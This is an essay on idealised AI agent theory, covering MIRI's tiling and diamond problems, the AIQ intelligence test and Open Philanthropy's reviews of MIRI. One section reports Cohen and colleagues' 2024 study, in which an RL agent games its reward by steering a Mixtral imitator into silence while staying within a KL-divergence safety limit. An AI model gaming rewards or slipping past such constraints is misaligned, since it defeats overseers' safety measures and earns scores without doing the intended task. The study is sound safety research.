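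In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a partial solution in HOL, a logic that computers use to check proofs. An outside reviewer explains it in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which the charitable funder Open Philanthropy compiled while considering a grant to MIRI. A system that assumes n + 1 extremely large infinite sets exist can trust the proofs of a system that assumes n. A designer can start with any number of these assumptions, but each generation uses one up. The reviewer thought that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried the method on a self-updating program.

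Another reviewer doubted that the problem would arise, because practical agents would rely mainly on rules of thumb. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates something that wouldn't work. But he agreed that people probably won't be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build, and that humans mostly manage to trust themselves without such proofs.

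The test was useful here because it showed that the first answer was empty and led to a well-defined problem. But it cannot show whether anyone building an AI system will encounter that problem. The problem may affect only agents that reason by proof, as Yudkowsky acknowledges.

### A computer the size of Jupiter

Soares looks for research problems by asking what would remain unsolved even if the challenge were far simpler. In his essay on MIRI's approach, he applies this question to an agent that runs on a Jupiter-sized computer and is meant to make diamond. He defines diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the difficulty isn't due to a vague goal. The agent has to model the world, predict the outcome of each plan, and rank the outcomes by how much diamond they contain. Soares thought nobody knew how to program any of these steps for such a goal.

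AIXI's hypotheses would not help, because they are black boxes. The agent cannot look inside them for carbon atoms or keep track of those atoms when its model of physics changes.

A commenter on the essay replied that this puzzle comes from assuming unlimited computation. AIXI can work with a single model and derive everything from its lowest level. A system with limited computation cannot calculate the behaviour of a rock from its particles, so it has to keep several models and use the detailed ones only when the extra precision is worth the time. When it discovers a deeper level, it adds a model and keeps the old ones, just as a jeweller who learns about quarks can still recognise a diamond.

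The commenter thought some difficulty would remain, because the system would still have to connect the right arrangements of particles to its existing concept of carbon. But every general AI system would need this ability, so the commenter expected researchers to develop it anyway, mostly by experiment. Soares had responded to a similar argument by saying that extra computing power cannot make a problem harder, because one can leave it unused. The commenter answered that assuming unlimited power can still lead people to focus on the wrong part of the problem.

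Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI system builds models of the world at several levels. He strongly expected the programmer to be able to explain the method and show how the system discovers something like general relativity. The alternative he mentioned was that the programmer wouldn't know, because the system was "just a big neural net" that had trained for a long time.

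The alternative is closer to how developers build AI systems in 2026. Language models can discuss a diamond as a gem, a crystal or a collection of particles, although nobody designed a data structure to link these descriptions. This supports the commenter's view that experiments would produce the ability. The problem of the goal remains, because developers train systems with examples and scores, and a system may learn to score highly without producing what the score was supposed to measure. Engineers have therefore largely got around the first problem Soares raised without the theory he wanted, but they have not solved the second.

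### Scoring agents by AIXI's standard

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is the most direct attempt to compare real agents with the ideal. They surveyed about 70 informal definitions and summarised them as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

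where V is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so simple environments count for more.

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A's expected reward is 0.8 in the maze and 0 in the card game, while agent B's is 0.4 in the maze and 1 in the card game. The table shows how the choice of universal machine, which sets the lengths of the programs, can determine which agent scores higher.

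| Program lengths | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Maze 3 bits, card game 5 bits | 0.100 | 0.081 |
| Maze 5 bits, card game 3 bits | 0.025 | 0.138 |

Nobody can calculate the full score. There are infinitely many environments, K is uncomputable, and no general test can identify the programs that will never return a reward. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore estimated it from a random sample. They called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ:

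1. Write a random program in BF, a language with eight instructions, to which they added one that produces random symbols.
2. Discard the program if it lacks the instructions for input and output, or if it runs for more than 1,000 steps in one cycle.
3. Let the agent interact with the program for a fixed number of cycles, and record its average reward.
4. Repeat with many programs and average the results.

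Short programs come up more often in a random sample, so the test gives them more weight without calculating K. The test also reverses the rewards in half the programs, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

In tests of 100,000 cycles, the agents finished in the order Legg and Veness expected. MC-AIXI-CTW did best, followed by three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. An agent that only tracked the average reward for each action came next, ahead of random play. In shorter tests, MC-AIXI-CTW did not lead, apparently because its more complicated model took longer to learn.

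Legg and Veness made small changes to the BF machine and the ranking hardly changed, but they did not try a different kind of machine. They expected a machine based on a list-processing language to favour agents good with lists, and one based on logical rules to favour agents good at logic. In theory the choice of machine can matter far more, because Leike and Hutter's result about an agent that does nothing holds for any computable policy.

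In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) repeated the experiments. The scores for the simpler agents agreed well with the originals, but those for MC-AIXI-CTW differed. Contrary to the original report, the number of available actions also somewhat affected the results. Vadinský found the test reliable overall, but sensitive to its settings and perhaps too simple to distinguish clearly between agents.

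Later results support that last concern. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) tested two methods that train neural networks, including PPO, which is also commonly used to fine-tune language models. Given enough training, both reached about the same maximum score as Q-learning, which dates from 1989. Legg and Veness describe a related test with very small environments, in which people also did no better than Q-learning.

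A higher AIQ shows that an agent has become better at learning the behaviour of small random programs, but this is weak evidence of progress toward general intelligence if people and modern neural networks score about the same as a simple algorithm.

### A prediction about imitators

There is more reason to think an ideal is useful if it predicts how existing systems behave. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) used Solomonoff induction to predict a weakness in a common safety method and then looked for it in a language model.

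Developers first train a language model to imitate human text, then train it further with rewards. The rewards never capture exactly what people want, so developers also penalise the model for moving too far from the original imitator. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is the average value of

log (probability under the new model / probability under the imitator)

over the things the new model does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the imitator stays silent throughout one conversation in 1,000. A new model that always stays silent has a divergence of only 6.9 nats, however long the conversations are. But if the people it imitates would never stay silent, its divergence from them is infinite. Staying close to an imitator therefore does not guarantee staying close to the people.

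Cohen and colleagues proved that this gap is hard to close when the imitator is Solomonoff's predictor. For every program that fits what people have done so far, another behaves identically until some new kind of event occurs, then does whatever earns the most reward. If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the second program has at least 2^(−30) times the weight of the first, and past data cannot distinguish the two. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximise reward while diverging from the imitator by at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, over its lifetime.

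More training data helps very little. It rules out events that have already happened, but simple new events keep occurring. The complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

In the experiment, the language model Mixtral served as the imitator and also played a student. The agent played a teacher, and its reward depended on how positive another model rated the student's replies. The researchers limited the agent's divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation.

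With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply was scored as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its allowance to start this pattern and almost none to continue it. With 10 nats, it also moved toward silence but kept the student silent less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original Mixtral teacher over the 20-nat agents 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agents 85% of the time.

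A model that always did something Mixtral does once in about 22,000 conversations would diverge from Mixtral by 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept answering with silence. Making the conversations longer without raising the limit did not make the agents more human. They gave empty replies about as often as before with a limit of 10 nats, and more often with a limit of 20.

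The result confirms that an agent can use a small allowance to switch an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not confirm the theorem's more worrying claim, that the best ways of earning reward are simple enough to need only a small allowance. A developer who had never heard of Solomonoff might also have predicted the silence, because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the safety method is weak than that Solomonoff induction explains the weakness.

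The theory also suggested a remedy, a "pessimistic" imitator that considers several plausible models of a person and gives each action the lowest probability any of them gives it. If three models give an action 10%, 4% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. If one of the models is correct, an agent close to this imitator is at least as close to the person. But the exact method takes far too much computation, and Cohen and colleagues did not know how to approximate it, so developers could not yet use it, though they could still learn from the warning.

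### What the reviewers thought of MIRI's work

In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers to assess MIRI's recent theoretical work. Two of the advisers, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's staff concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its theoretical agenda was less promising than other safety research. They compared the work to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

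Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, although it decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. The funder's staff were unsure of their assessment, partly because few people were qualified to judge the work. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with describing the problem of aligning AI with human values long before most others did.

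Soares had predicted lukewarm reviews. For a paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, he gave a 60% chance that outside reviewers would find it middling and a 20% chance that they would find it good. But MIRI expected this response whether or not the research had made progress, so the reviews were weak evidence either way.

Soares's best argument was that the reviewers had judged related papers separately. One paper showed how to respect logical relations between statements, for example by never giving two contradictory statements probabilities that add up to more than 1. Another showed how to learn from patterns, such as the frequencies of the digits of π. He agreed that neither paper was very compelling alone. Surprisingly, the simplest versions of the two methods didn't fit together, and work on combining them led to logical induction. Open Philanthropy's advisers saw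 that result only in unpublished form, and no outside reviewer assessed it.

The two sides also disagreed about what good research looks like. One reviewer preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects Q-learning's tendency to overestimate rewards and improved the performance of real systems. Soares thought other researchers would do such work anyway. When another reviewer complained that an algorithm took exponential time, Soares replied that MIRI was starting from uncomputable ideals, so a computable method was progress.

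Before the reviews, Yudkowsky wrote that the ideas that eventually make AI safe will probably be simple, and that reviewers will think they could have had them too. This is hard to reconcile with his warning about papers that are too easy to write. A simple paper may contain a deep idea or an empty one, and readers cannot tell which from its difficulty. Soares hoped that MIRI's intuitions would be easier to judge once it had a record of solving its problems or failing to.

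Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* announced $3.75 million in continued support for MIRI over three years, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* announced about $2.65 million more over two. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its remaining team working on the theory of agents left later that year.

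Events so far support the reviewers' view. Deep learning produced the leading AI systems, which is the scenario where the reviewers thought MIRI's theory would help least, and logical induction has not become a practical method. The theory might have had more influence if AI had developed more slowly or by other means, so its limited influence only partly reflects its quality.

### How long should one wait?

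Soares compares MIRI's problems to those of probability theory before Kolmogorov's axioms, when paradoxes were common. In the discussion of the MIRI essay, he adds the more recent example of 1970s expert systems, which handled uncertainty with improvised rules. Judea Pearl and others then developed networks of probabilities that replaced a whole class of these systems. A commenter replied that the networks took over only in a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks later replaced far more expert systems.

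Gamblers and life insurers used probability long before Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933. In 1654, Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game. Suppose the first player to win three rounds takes 64 coins, and the game stops at two rounds to one. The trailing player would need to win two rounds in a row, which has a chance of 1/4, so the leader should get 48 coins. Gamblers could use this answer at once. The history of probability is therefore a good reason to be patient about missing foundations, but a weaker reason to wait for a theory that has few uses of its own.

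The claims that supporters make for an ideal determine what would count against it. A proof can refute a claim that the ideal is optimal. For example, Meulemans and colleagues recall a conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment. The conjecture turned out to be false, because a bad universal prior can prevent AIXI from doing so.

Supporters who treat the ideal as a target should worry if closer approximations do no better with the same computing time. Even when computing time was not held equal, the AIQ results for MC-AIXI-CTW were mixed. More search consistently raised its score, but using more than eight bits of context did not clearly help. Legg and Veness thought the extra context might help in longer tests.

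Warnings need a different test, which is whether the predicted problem appears in real systems. If imitators and training methods improved and agents trained with a small divergence limit still behaved like people, that would count against the prediction of Cohen and colleagues. If AI systems helped design their successors for years without meeting any difficulty like the tiling problem, the problem would probably be a product of the logical setting in which MIRI studied it.

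The claim that an ideal supplies useful concepts is the hardest to find evidence against, because supporters can always say that the concepts will matter later. Their case would be weak if engineers solved the problem without those concepts and then found no use for them in improving the system or explaining its failures.
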